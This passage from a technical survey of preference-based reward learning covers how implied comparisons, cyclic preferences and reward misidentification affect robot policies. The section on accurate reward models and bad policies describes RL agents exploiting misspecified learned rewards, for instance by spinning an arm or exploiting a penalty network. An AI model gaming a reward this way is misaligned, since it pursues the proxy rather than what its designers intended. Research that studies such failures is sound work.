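Muslimani and colleagues also reused the human ratings that Kharyal and colleagues had collected for Reacher and Hopper. They turned each person's ratings into pairs and dropped the ties, so 159 ratings for Reacher yielded between 9,195 and 11,181 comparisons. They used the same pairs to train with both losses, so cross-entropy also got any benefit from the implied comparisons.

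Soft-TAC did better than cross-entropy for six of the seven people on Reacher (one-sided p = 0.055) and for three of the six on Hopper. Averaging over people also allows a rough comparison with R4 and RbRL. Higher values are better on both tasks.

| Loss | Reacher | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| RbRL | −44.6 | 724 |
| Cross-entropy on implied pairs | −30.6 | 991 |
| Soft-TAC on implied pairs | −23.3 | 1,011 |
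| R4 | −27.7 | 1,410 |

The first and last rows come from a different study, with smaller networks and only 100 ratings per person, so small differences mean little. On Reacher, cross-entropy on the implied pairs comes close to R4, which suggests that much of R4's lead over RbRL there comes from using the order of the ratings, not from the specific loss. On Hopper, R4 is more than 40% ahead of cross-entropy despite having fewer ratings. Ranking several trajectories jointly may help on that task, but so might the different training set-up, since neither study trained both R4 and cross-entropy.

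## Comparisons that contradict each other

Every method described so far assumes that one consistent ranking lies behind people's answers. Some answers fit no ranking, as when a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If such a cycle comes from a mistake, collecting more labels or deleting an answer will fix it, but a preference that really is cyclic requires a different kind of reward model.

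### Three causes

The simplest cause is random error. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. The three answers form a cycle 9% of the time. In 90% of those cycles, the only mistake is on A against C. A single mistake on A against B, or on B against C, produces a different consistent ranking, so many mistakes don't create cycles.

A person's criteria can also shift between questions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes pairs in which one trajectory has the higher sum of rewards while the other shows better decisions. Suppose three clips rank A, B, C by sum of rewards and C, B, A by quality of decisions. Someone who judges A against B and B against C by reward, but A against C by decisions, will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences form a cycle even though each is correct by the criterion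 used.

Models that compare trajectories can be inconsistent too. *Event2Reward* (2026) tested one on 433 pairs of robot recordings, each with one success and one failure. Swapping the order of the recordings changed the model's choice in 7.2% of pairs. The model was right 99.3% of the time when the success came second and 92.6% when it came first, which shows a bias towards the second recording. Asking in both orders would expose this bias, which asking again in the same order wouldn't remove.

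The third cause is disagreement among raters. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) repeats an argument by Swamy and colleagues that raters with different views often produce intransitive preferences when their answers are pooled, even though each rater can be consistent.

### Do individuals have cyclic preferences?

The classic evidence comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), in which the psychologist Amos Tversky offered students pairs of gambles from a series where each gamble had a slightly better chance of winning but a smaller prize than the one before. When two gambles were close in the series, some students ignored the small difference in chances and chose the bigger prize. When the gambles were far apart, the same students chose the better chance. Their choices formed cycles that recurred over repeated sessions. Tversky had selected these students because they seemed prone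 to this pattern, so the experiment shows that such cycles can happen but not that they are common.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reanalysed such data and ran a new experiment. They concluded that nearly all the choices were compatible with people who have a transitive order at any given moment but sometimes change it. The test rests on a simple limit. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". If each answer comes from some ranking, and which ranking it comes from doesn't depend on the question, then

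$$P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ C)+P(C\succ A)\le 2.$$

Someone who gives each of these three answers 65% of the time appears to have a cyclic preference, since they give each answer more often than its opposite. But the three probabilities add up to 1.95, which is below 2, so a transitive order that changes between answers can explain them. Random flips can't push the sum above 2 either.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Tversky to support the claim that human preferences often show cyclic patterns, but his experiments don't establish that cycles are frequent. A viewer comparing clips of a robot may ignore a small difference in smoothness and notice a large one, much as people did with differences between Tversky's gambles. That makes cycles plausible for trajectories, but the gambles can't show how frequent they would be.

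### The majority cycle

Three raters are enough to produce a cycle without any error.

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If each rater compares all three pairs, each segment wins three of its six comparisons. The Bradley-Terry fit matches each segment's expected number of wins to its actual number, so it gives all three segments the same score. It therefore predicts 50% for every pair, although every majority is two to one. This fit is the closest Bradley-Terry model in the sense Pukdee and colleagues describe.

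The training loss hardly reveals the problem, because equal scores give an average loss of 0.693 per label, and even a model that predicted every majority correctly would have 0.637. The scores alone also don't distinguish this group from three people who are indifferent. Equal scores are still defensible, because whichever segment the policy produces, two of the three raters would prefer another one.

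Implied comparisons make these contradictions worse. Suppose the raters compare only A with B and B with C, and the program keeps the majority answers, A over B and B over C. Transitivity then adds A over C, which two of the three raters reject. Fitting the individual labels instead gives A over C a probability of 80%.

Applying transitivity to each rater separately avoids false inferences but still distorts the data. Rater 1's two answers imply a preference for A over C. Rater 2 ranks B first and rater 3 ranks it last, so their answers don't show which of A and C they prefer. The training set would contain rater 1's vote for A over C but not the other two raters' votes for C over A.

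If three raters each ranked three trajectories at random, their rankings would form a majority cycle 5.6% of the time (12 of the 216 possible combinations). Raters who mostly agree would produce fewer cycles. Soft-TAC's guarantee about wrong labels does not resolve these cycles, because it treats the minority's answers as mistakes, and here the majority's answers contradict each other.

### How far to trust an implied comparison

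For random errors, we can calculate how reliable an implied comparison is. Suppose all six orders of A, B and C are equally likely beforehand, 10% of labels are wrong, and the labels say A over B and B over C. If the true order is A, B, C, both labels are right, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Four other orders make exactly one label right, with probability 0.09 each, and the reverse order makes both wrong, with probability 0.01. A is above C in the first order and in two of the four, so

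$$P(A\succ C\mid\text{labels})=\frac{0.81+2\times0.09}{0.81+4\times0.09+0.01}=\frac{0.99}{1.18}\approx 83.9\%.$$

The same calculation gives 83.9% for A over B and for B over C, so the implied comparison is exactly as reliable as the two observed ones. The label A over B would be 90% reliable on its own, but B's win over C is evidence that B is good, which makes A's win over B a little more doubtful.

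Asking directly about A and C adds much more. The table shows how likely different relations are to be true and how often three labels contradict each other.

| Labels wrong | A over C, implied only | A over C, confirmed by a third label | Each label, if the three form a cycle | Three labels form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.9% | 97.9% | 63.3% | 9% |
| 20% | 72.7% | 91.4% | 60.0% | 16% |
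| 30% | 64.1% | 80.6% | 56.7% | 21% |

If one label prefers A to B and another prefers B to C, transitivity implies that A is preferred to C. With a 10% error rate, a third label comparing A and C directly would contradict this 23% of the time. A method that adds A over C without asking for the third label can't use it to check the first two for errors.

When 10% of labels are wrong, the first segment in a chain of three labels is better than the last with 81.6% probability, and this probability stays at about 82% for longer chains. The chance that every label is right keeps falling as the chain grows, but a wrong label in the middle is only weak evidence of how the two ends compare.

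These figures are based on the assumption that every pair is equally easy to misjudge. If people mostly confuse similar segments, an implied comparison can be more reliable than the labels behind it. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, each label was right 70% of the time and the implied comparison was right 84.5% of the time. This may be part of why LiRE performed well in its tests with wrong labels. When people's criteria shift between pairs, the figures can greatly overstate how reliable implied comparisons are. If someone's preferences form a stable cycle, the implied answer is always the opposite of the one they would give.

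### Removing cycles before computing rewards

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, treat cycles as random errors and delete them. Their method, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), trains language models, so it compares written answers, not trajectories. A model writes several answers to a prompt, and a second language model acts as the judge. TCR then works as follows:

1. The judge compares every pair of answers. Each strict preference becomes an arrow in a preference graph, and ties produce no arrow.
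2. The program puts the answers in order. An answer with no losses goes to the front and one with no wins goes to the back. If neither exists, the answer with the most wins minus losses goes next to the front. The program repeats this with the answers that remain.
3. It deletes every arrow that disagrees with this order.
4. Each answer's reward is its number of wins minus its number of losses among the arrows that are left.

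Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. Counting wins minus losses gives +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. If TCR puts A first, the order is A, B, C, D, and only D's win over A has to be removed. The rewards for A, B, C and D then become +2, +1, −1 and −2.

However, this result depends on chance, because A and B were tied when the program chose which to put first. Had it chosen B, it would have deleted two arrows instead of one. TCR uses this quick approximation because finding the smallest set of deletions is too slow in general. The problem is worse in a cycle of only three answers, where each has one win and one loss. Whichever answer the program picks first gets a reward of +1 and the last gets −1, although the evidence is symmetrical. For the majority cycle, equal Bradley-Terry scores are a better summary.

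Liu and colleagues argue that the deleted arrows are mostly mistakes. In simulations with 8 to 12 items and 10% to 30% wrong answers, 85% of the arrows that TCR deleted were wrong, compared with 20% of all arrows. Larger graphs help because they contain more comparisons that can contradict a mistake. With three items and 10% errors, the arrow that TCR deletes from a cycle is wrong 37% of the time, by the calculation above. The simulations also start from a true ranking, so they can't show that cycles in real data are errors.

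### How often judges contradict themselves

With four answers per prompt, the judges produced at least one cycle on about 5% to 9% of prompts, with rates of 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. With its usual instructions, Qwen3-32B had a cycle rate of 6.7% and chose the better answer 85.7% of the time. Instructing it to call a tie whenever in doubt reduced its cycle rate to 2.3%, but also reduced its accuracy to 76.8%.

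These cycle rates are surprisingly low for judges that make so many mistakes. If 14% of Qwen3-32B's judgments were wrong independently, about a third of the prompts would contain a cycle. A rate of 5% to 9% corresponds to an independent error rate of only 2% or 3%. Most of the judge's mistakes must therefore fit into a consistent ranking, so removing cycles can't correct them. These mistakes either only swap neighbours in the ranking or come from a stable bias, such as favouring long answers.

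### Does removing cycles help?

The main experiment trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, averaged over five runs. The model scored 49.1% before training.

| How the program turns comparisons into rewards | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won, cycles left in | 51.6% |
| Delete a random arrow from each cycle | 51.6% |
| Reverse a random arrow in each cycle | 51.0% |
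| HodgeRank | 52.5% |
| TCR | 52.9% |

TCR also did best on five of the seven measures in the main comparison, and on five of seven with a smaller model and a different training algorithm. Its 1.3-point lead over the plain win rate is just under two standard errors.

The HodgeRank result gives some idea of the noise. HodgeRank finds the scores whose differences best fit all the comparisons by least squares. When the judge compares every pair, each answer's score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of answers. Once training normalises these scores, they give the same reward as the share of wins, except perhaps in how ties are treated. The two methods should therefore perform almost identically, yet they differ by 0.9 points.

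On the other hand, TCR beat the share of wins by 0.8 to 1.7 points with all four sets of judge instructions that Liu and colleagues tried. There may well be a small benefit, but it would be puzzling, because on a prompt without a cycle TCR deletes nothing and gives essentially the same rewards as the share of wins. With groups of four, the whole difference would have to come from fewer than one prompt in ten.

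TCR is also hard to apply to human comparisons of trajectories. It needs comparisons of nearly every pair in a group, which means about 28 questions for eight clips. And TCR would have nothing to remove from SeqRank's trees or LiRE's lists, which never contain a loop.

### Penalising intransitive triples

A program can also discourage cycles during training. This could be useful for a model that looks at two trajectories together, but not for a standard reward model, whose scores are always transitive. *Robometer* (2026) trains a network that takes two robot recordings and predicts which one better satisfies an instruction. These predictions can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Separate outputs of the same network estimate progress at each frame and whether the task has succeeded.

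*PreResQ-R1* (2025) adds a reward for transitivity to a model that judges the quality of images. It takes three images at a time and evaluates all three pairwise relations together, because getting individual pairs right doesn't guarantee a consistent overall ranking. The same idea could carry over to three trajectories. A natural quantity to penalise is the sum of the log-odds around the loop,

$$\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BC}+\ell_{CA},\qquad \ell_{AB}=\ln\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)},$$

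which is zero in every Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier example that no Bradley-Terry model fits, with probabilities of 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C, the sum is 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.41 = 1.29, although there is no cycle. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a related measure for language-model judges, comparing their win rates with those that a Bradley-Terry model would predict. It picks up such deviations even when the judge's choices don't form an outright cycle.

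A penalty of this kind needs no labels, so it could use any three recordings. But it measures only whether the model's preferences are consistent with each other, so a model that always preferred the longer recording would incur no penalty, even if its preferences were inaccurate.

### Treating cycles as real

The opposite approach is to let the model represent cycles. The general preference model gives each item a vector $v$ instead of a single score, and the log-odds that A beats B are

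$$s(A,B)=v_A^{\top}W v_B,\qquad W^{\top}=-W.$$

The condition on the matrix $W$ ensures that swapping A and B reverses the sign of the score. In two dimensions, we can picture the items as points on a circle, where each item beats everything within the half-turn ahead of it. Three items spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors. With vectors of length 1 and the simplest $W$, each beats the next with probability 0.70. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains language models with scores of this kind, combining several two-dimensional subspaces.

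The circle cannot represent an item that beats every member of a cycle. All the members would have to lie within the half-turn ahead of that item, but they are spread around the whole circle. Adding dimensions solves this for some cycles, but Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed number of dimensions is enough for all of them.

Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model therefore adds an ordinary reward:

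$$s(A,B)=r(A)-r(B)+v_A^{\top}W v_B.$$

The design rests on a theorem that any pairwise preference score, expressed as log-odds, splits uniquely into a transitive part and a cyclic part. For a finite set of equally weighted items, an item's reward is its average log-odds against every item in the set, itself included. The transitive part is the difference between two items' rewards, and the cyclic part is the rest of the score. An item with a large enough reward is preferred to every item in a cycle.

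In the example with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, the average log-odds are 0.42 for A, 0 for B and −0.42 for C. Used as rewards, these averages give almost the same predictions as the closest Bradley-Terry model. The remainder is a pure cycle with log-odds of 0.43 for A over B, B over C and C over A. For the majority cycle, all three rewards are zero and the log-odds are entirely cyclic.

A trained network separates the ordinary ranking from the cyclic part less cleanly. A clean separation requires the vectors to average to zero, but in one of Huang and colleagues' models they averaged (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic part probably included some of the ordinary ranking.

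### Results of the hybrid model

Huang and colleagues first built artificial preferences in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats all three. HRC learned to recognise the dominant answer faster than a four-dimensional general preference model and reached a higher final accuracy. A two-dimensional general preference model failed to learn the cycle. These results confirm that HRC can represent such preferences when they exist.

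They then trained reward models on about 80,000 real pairs of answers and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the model mostly has to pick the best of four answers.

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | General preference model (best) | HRC (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The gains are small, and some changes that Huang and colleagues tested as checks shifted average accuracy by as much. With the larger of two vector sizes on Llama, removing the limit on vector length raised accuracy from 70.7% to 71.3%. They highlight HRC's better handling of questions with several equally good answers, but its lead there on Llama, 74.5% to 73.5%, is one question out of 102. More importantly, picking a correct answer from four doesn't require a cyclic preference, so HRC could do better because its extra parameters help it fit the data.

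Training a policy on cyclic preferences also needs a different goal, because there may be no option that beats every other. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, aim for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. If three options form a symmetrical cycle, that policy picks each one a third of the time. A robot would then switch at random between three ways of walking, which few users would want if the cycle were only an artefact of their labels.

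Huang and colleagues train towards such an equilibrium in rounds. With their usual setting, the transitive part has weight $1+1/\sqrt t$ in round $t$ and the cyclic part has weight $1-1/\sqrt t$. With preference models based on Gemma-2B, the resulting policy won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard after three rounds, against 40.9% with Bradley-Terry and 42.1% with the general preference model. This gain is larger than any on RewardBench 2. But it is hard to credit to cycles, because the cyclic part has no weight in the first round and only 0.42 in the third, against 1.58 for the transitive part.

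### Telling an error from a real cycle

The most direct test is to ask the same three questions again. With a 10% error rate, the same cycle would recur 7% of the time for someone with a true ranking and 73% of the time for someone whose preference really is cyclic. The second round should swap the left and right clips, to rule out a bias like the one in *Event2Reward*'s comparator, and should come late enough that people don't answer from memory.

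With more repetitions, researchers can also check whether the three frequencies add up to more than 2. If someone gives each answer in the cycle 80% of the time, the sum is 2.4. With twenty answers per question, that is about 2.6 standard errors above the limit of 2. This takes 60 labels for three clips, so it suits a small study better than routine data collection.

Group disagreement is easier to detect if each label records who gave it. If the pooled answers form a cycle but each person's own answers are transitive, separate reward models for different raters make more sense than a single model that allows cycles. Without the raters' identities, a majority cycle looks the same as a cycle produced by one person who keeps changing their mind.

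A cycle that recurs within one person could come from using different criteria for different pairs, as with Tversky's gambles. Researchers could test this by asking the person to judge the same clips on speed alone, and then on smoothness alone. If the cycle disappears both times, clearer instructions or a separate reward for each criterion would solve the problem. Only a cycle that persists under a single criterion would be good evidence for a model like HRC.

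None of these tests works on independently sampled pairs, because those rarely share clips. B-Pref's scripted teachers don't help either, because none of them consistently produces a strict cycle. It would be easy to program a teacher that judges similar clips by speed and very different ones by smoothness. Experiments with it would show how much harm implied comparisons do when preferences really are intransitive.

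## Whether a better ranking gives a better policy

The agent can learn the wrong behaviour even if every answer fits one ranking and the reward model reproduces that ranking exactly. A ranking orders whole trajectories, but reinforcement learning uses the reward of each step and often produces trajectories that nobody has ranked.

### Two rewards for one ranking

Suppose there are three kinds of step, x, y and z. A person ranks three recordings of two steps each, with A = (x, y) first, B = (x, z) second and C = (z, z) last. Two quite different rewards fit this ranking.

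| Reward for x, y, z | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Repeat x |
| 1, 2, 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Repeat y |

If the first reward is the true one, an agent trained on the second repeats y and earns 2. That is half of what it could have earned and less than recording A earned.

A and B differ only in their second step, so preferring A means that y is better than z. Preferring B to C means that x is better than z. The implied comparison, A over C, means that x and y together are worth more than two z's, which already follows from the first two preferences. No comparison shows whether x or y is better, and the Bradley-Terry loss treats them symmetrically with or without the implied comparison. If x and y have equal rewards when training starts, their rewards stay equal. In a network, whether the agent repeats x or y would depend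 on accidents such as the initial weights.

Asking for a preference between (x, z) and (y, z) would resolve the ambiguity. Knowing the strength of the preferences would too, because A's return exceeds B's by the difference between the rewards for y and z, and B's exceeds C's by the difference between the rewards for x and z. Even exact returns wouldn't be enough if every recording contained x and y equally often, because they would determine only the sum of the two rewards. That ambiguity is harmless if the agent can't separate the two steps either, for example because a gripper has to close before it can pull.

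### A counterexample with three actions

In their 2026 work on imperfect demonstrators, Kim and colleagues construct a case where minimizing T-REX's loss leads to the wrong action although every label is correct. The case has one state and three actions, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. One demonstrator always takes action 1 and another always takes action 3. Two more take action 1 a small share of the time, say 5%, and otherwise take action 2. There are three labels, each ranking one of the other demonstrators above the one who always takes action 3.

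The rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1. Action 3 gets nothing, since moving its reward to action 2 improves the fit to all three labels. If action 1 gets $t$ and action 2 gets $1-t$, training maximizes

$$2\ln\sigma\big(0.05\,t+0.95\,(1-t)\big)+\ln\sigma(t),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This expression falls all the way from $t=0$ to $t=1$, so action 1 gets 0 and action 2 gets 1. An agent trained on this reward always takes action 2 and earns nothing, although one of the demonstrators was perfect.

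The learned reward doesn't fully fit the labels, because it gives the perfect demonstrator and the worst one the same return. Any split of the reward between actions 1 and 2 would agree with all three labels. But the total is capped at 1 and two of the labels depend mostly on action 2, so putting all the reward on action 2 gives the lowest loss. Even with a cap of 10, actions 1 and 2 get about 4.7 and 5.3, so the wrong action still gets the higher reward.

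The example also works only because no label compares the perfect demonstrator with the two mixed ones. Adding one such label gives action 1 about 94% of the reward, and adding both gives it all of the reward. T-REX normally trains on pairs from a complete ranking, which would include these comparisons. The example therefore shows a problem with missing comparisons more than with rankings, and it proves that failures exist but not how common they are.

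Kim and colleagues' own method takes an upper limit on how far each demonstrator is from optimal and keeps every reward that satisfies all the limits. In this example the limit for the perfect demonstrator is zero, so the method is given something that T-REX has to infer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a constant reward also satisfies every limit, and show that comparisons with a known minimum gap help to exclude it. The gaps add up along a chain of comparisons, so the best and worst policies in the chain must differ by at least the total.

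### Accurate reward models, bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the same problem in neural networks with plenty of data. Their three simulated tasks were moving a robot arm's tip to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They recorded expert policies with varying amounts of added noise and used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories. A set of 324 trajectories has exactly that many pairs, so the reward models seem to have learned from a complete ranking.

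| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher return to the bad policy than to the good policy trained on the true reward, so poor reinforcement learning doesn't explain these results. On Reacher, the returns were 45.0 for the bad policy and 3.4 for the good one.

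Each reward model had learned a pattern that was common in the recordings but was not what made them good. In Reacher, fast joint movement coincided with slightly higher rewards, and the agent learned to fold its arm and spin. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, and the reward model learned to reward reducing the signed distance between spoon and mouth. That distance keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the person's head. In the scratching task, the reward model favoured certain joint movements, so the agent turned the last section of its arm in circles.

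Test accuracy was also a poor predictor of which reward model would produce the best policy. When Tien and colleagues used B-Pref's stochastic and skip teachers, test accuracy was at least as high as with the oracle, but the policies were far worse. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data. The rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean labels on the states in the recordings, but further from it on the states that the trained agents visited.

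Missing information was similarly harmful in a separate feeding experiment, where success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model couldn't observe the food. An agent trained on the true reward reached 99% without observing the food, so only the reward model needed this information.

Tien and colleagues tried penalising the agent for leaving the states in the recordings, but performance got worse because the agent learned to exploit the penalty, which came from another trained network. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved performance on Reacher. It didn't help on the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the true reward also depends on. They also recommended collecting labels repeatedly during training, as Christiano and colleagues had done, because a person who sees the spinning arm can reject it.

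### Asking for the reason

Some later work tried to reduce this confusion without collecting new behaviour to label. IMPEC (2024) changes which recordings people compare. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) instead collects a short reason with each preference, such as "avoids collisions".

Their method, ReCouPLe, represents a trajectory as a vector $\phi$ and the reason as a vector $\psi$ from a pretrained language model. It then splits the trajectory's vector into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

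$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel.$$

The reward is the product of $\phi$ and a vector for the task description, so it splits into the same two parts. Training fits the Bradley-Terry model to the part along the reason. In the stricter of two versions, it also pushes the other part to be equal for the two trajectories. If the reason is that a cube is larger, the cube's colour should then no longer explain the preference, unless the network encodes colour along the same direction as the reason.

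In the main test, a robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. The researchers then swapped the colours. On picking, a standard reward model got 54% of the swapped pairs right and one trained on both tasks got 60%, while the stricter version of ReCouPLe got 82%. When only a quarter of the preferences came with reasons, it got 78%.

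Learning from camera images made the confusion worse. In a version with picking and pushing, the standard model fell to 17% on picking, well below chance, so it was mostly following colour. ReCouPLe reached 71%. With four tasks, the standard multi-task model rose to 53% and ReCouPLe to 96%, so more varied tasks removed part of the confusion even for the model that was given no reasons.

The improvement carried over to policies. After the swap, agents trained on ReCouPLe's rewards generally succeeded more often than the baselines. Hwang and colleagues also report up to twice the baselines' success rate on a new Meta-World task for which the reward model had no labels.

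However, these experiments were all in simulation, and a program supplied the reasons, always the same one for the cubes. People may give vague reasons or leave out the one that mattered. A reason also identifies a feature but doesn't specify how the reward depends on it. Someone who prefers a clip "because the spoon got closer to the mouth" hasn't said how to reward a spoon that is behind the head.

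### Comparing moments instead of recordings

The *Event2Reward* experiments compare two ways of using failed attempts to train a robot's reward. The agent receives the task's own reward for success, plus a bonus for progress at each step:

$$\gamma\,p_{t+1}-p_t.$$

Here $p_t$ is a model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much of the task is complete at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The bonus is useful only if the estimate rises when the robot makes progress and falls when it loses progress. A label that marks one attempt as a success and another as a failure doesn't identify the step where the failed attempt went wrong, such as when the robot dropped a cup.

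All versions started from the same model, which had been trained to predict how far through a successful recording each frame comes. Two versions continued this training and also trained on 2,559 more recordings of successes and failures. The first was trained to choose the successful recording from a pair. The second was trained on progress relations, which compare moments within one recording. For instance, after the robot drops a cup, the progress estimate has to be at least 0.1 lower than it was just before.

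The preference version chose correctly in 95.0% of held-out pairs, averaged over ten tasks, and in 98.3% on the four tasks used for reinforcement learning. The table shows the agents' results on those four tasks, with five seeds each. The second column gives the share of frames after a lasting loss of progress that the model scored lower than the frame before the loss. This share was measured on nine tasks.

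| Training of the progress model | Losses recognised | Success averaged over training | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, task reward only | – | 14.9% | 27.1% |
| Progress labels | 41.6% | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Progress labels and trajectory preferences | 48.6% | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Progress relations only | 58.9% | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| Progress labels and progress relations | 54.5% | 36.7% | 74.7% |

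Adding trajectory preferences barely changed the average success rate, while adding progress relations nearly doubled it. A control with the same mix of recordings but no loss for the relations averaged 19.1%, so the improvement came from the relations. Results varied a lot between seeds, but progress relations beat preferences by more than two standard errors.

The version trained only on relations was the best at recognising losses but produced the worst agents. Its estimates all lay between about 0.001 and 0.005, so the bonus was close to zero whatever the robot did. A good ranking of individual moments can therefore be useless for training if the estimates are on the wrong scale.

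The comparison is weaker evidence against ordinary preference learning than it looks. In the preference version, one output of the network was used to make the choices, and a separate progress output supplied the bonus. The two outputs shared most of their weights, but nothing required them to agree. In a standard reward model, the step rewards that the agent receives add up to the returns that the labels compare. Telling a success from a failure is also easier than most of the judgments people make in preference-based reinforcement learning.

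Progress relations are still comparisons, but they can take little time to collect. In the real-robot experiments, marking the events in five imperfect recordings took a person about a minute per task.

### Data sets that hide a wrong reward

A wrong reward can also go unnoticed when the policy's test score barely depends on the reward. Offline algorithms usually penalise an agent for departing from the recorded actions. If the reward is constant, only this penalty affects what the agent learns, so it imitates the recordings. Suppose 95 of 100 recordings show a robot successfully opening a drawer. Imitation then succeeds about 95% of the time, and even a perfect reward can add only about five percentage points. If only 30 recordings show success, a good reward could add up to about 70.

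Choi and colleagues collected new recordings for LiRE because of this problem, which also made TROFI's results on the 3D game uninformative. Results can also mislead when an agent can score well just by surviving, as in some of D-REX's Atari games. For ReCouPLe, Hwang and colleagues used recordings of mixed quality so that plain imitation wouldn't produce a successful policy.

A fair test should run the same offline algorithm with the true reward and with a constant one. If the two results are close, the data set can't be used to tell a good ranking method from a bad one. A third run should use a reward model trained on shuffled labels, to control for the possibility that learned rewards are simply easier to optimise, which seems to have helped TROFI.

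Accuracy should be measured on the trained agent's behavior as well as on more recordings of the old kind. Tien and colleagues' 1,770 test pairs didn't reveal that the Reacher reward was wrong. A single comparison between the spinning arm and a recording that reached the target would have shown the error, and a person could make that comparison without knowing the true reward.

### How many trajectories offline learning needs

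Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that labels on whole trajectories can be enough. They first assume that each of $n$ recordings has $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, and a single label whose average is the true return. Their algorithm learns step rewards that fit these labels and judges each policy pessimistically where the data leave room for doubt. Ignoring logarithms, and assuming that the models can represent the true rewards and values, its shortfall from the best policy is at most on the order of

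$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}.$$

$C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states, actions and steps, of how often the best policy takes that action in that state at that step to how often this appears in the recordings. Reaching a shortfall of $\epsilon$ takes about $H^4C/\epsilon^2$ trajectories. Doubling the task length $H$ multiplies that number by 16, or by 4 if the allowed shortfall doubles too.

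No algorithm can do much better. Ren and Xie prove a matching lower bound using tasks with only two actions, no randomness in the environment and $C$ of at most 2. These tasks are hard because $H$ rewards are compressed into one label, which adds a factor of $H$ to the bound compared with seeing the reward at every step.

With pairwise preferences, the guarantee depends on $H$ and $C$ in the same way, apart from constants that come from the preference model. Separate pairs are therefore enough in principle, without a ranking or any implied comparisons. But the theorem assumes that people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, and an oracle teacher doesn't.

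The opening example also fails the coverage condition. In its three recordings, x appears only as a first step and y only as a second, so repeating either one requires a step that the recordings don't contain at that position. This makes $C$ infinite.

The guarantee also depends on the goal being a sum of rewards over steps. Ren and Xie prove that if a trajectory succeeds only when every step is right, any offline method may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories for $H$ steps, even with good coverage. For 20 steps, that is about a million. Suppose the recorded actions were chosen at random from two options at each step, only one of which is right. Almost every recording then fails and gets the same label, whether it went wrong at the first step or the last. Comparing two failures helps only if the person comparing them gives credit for partial progress.
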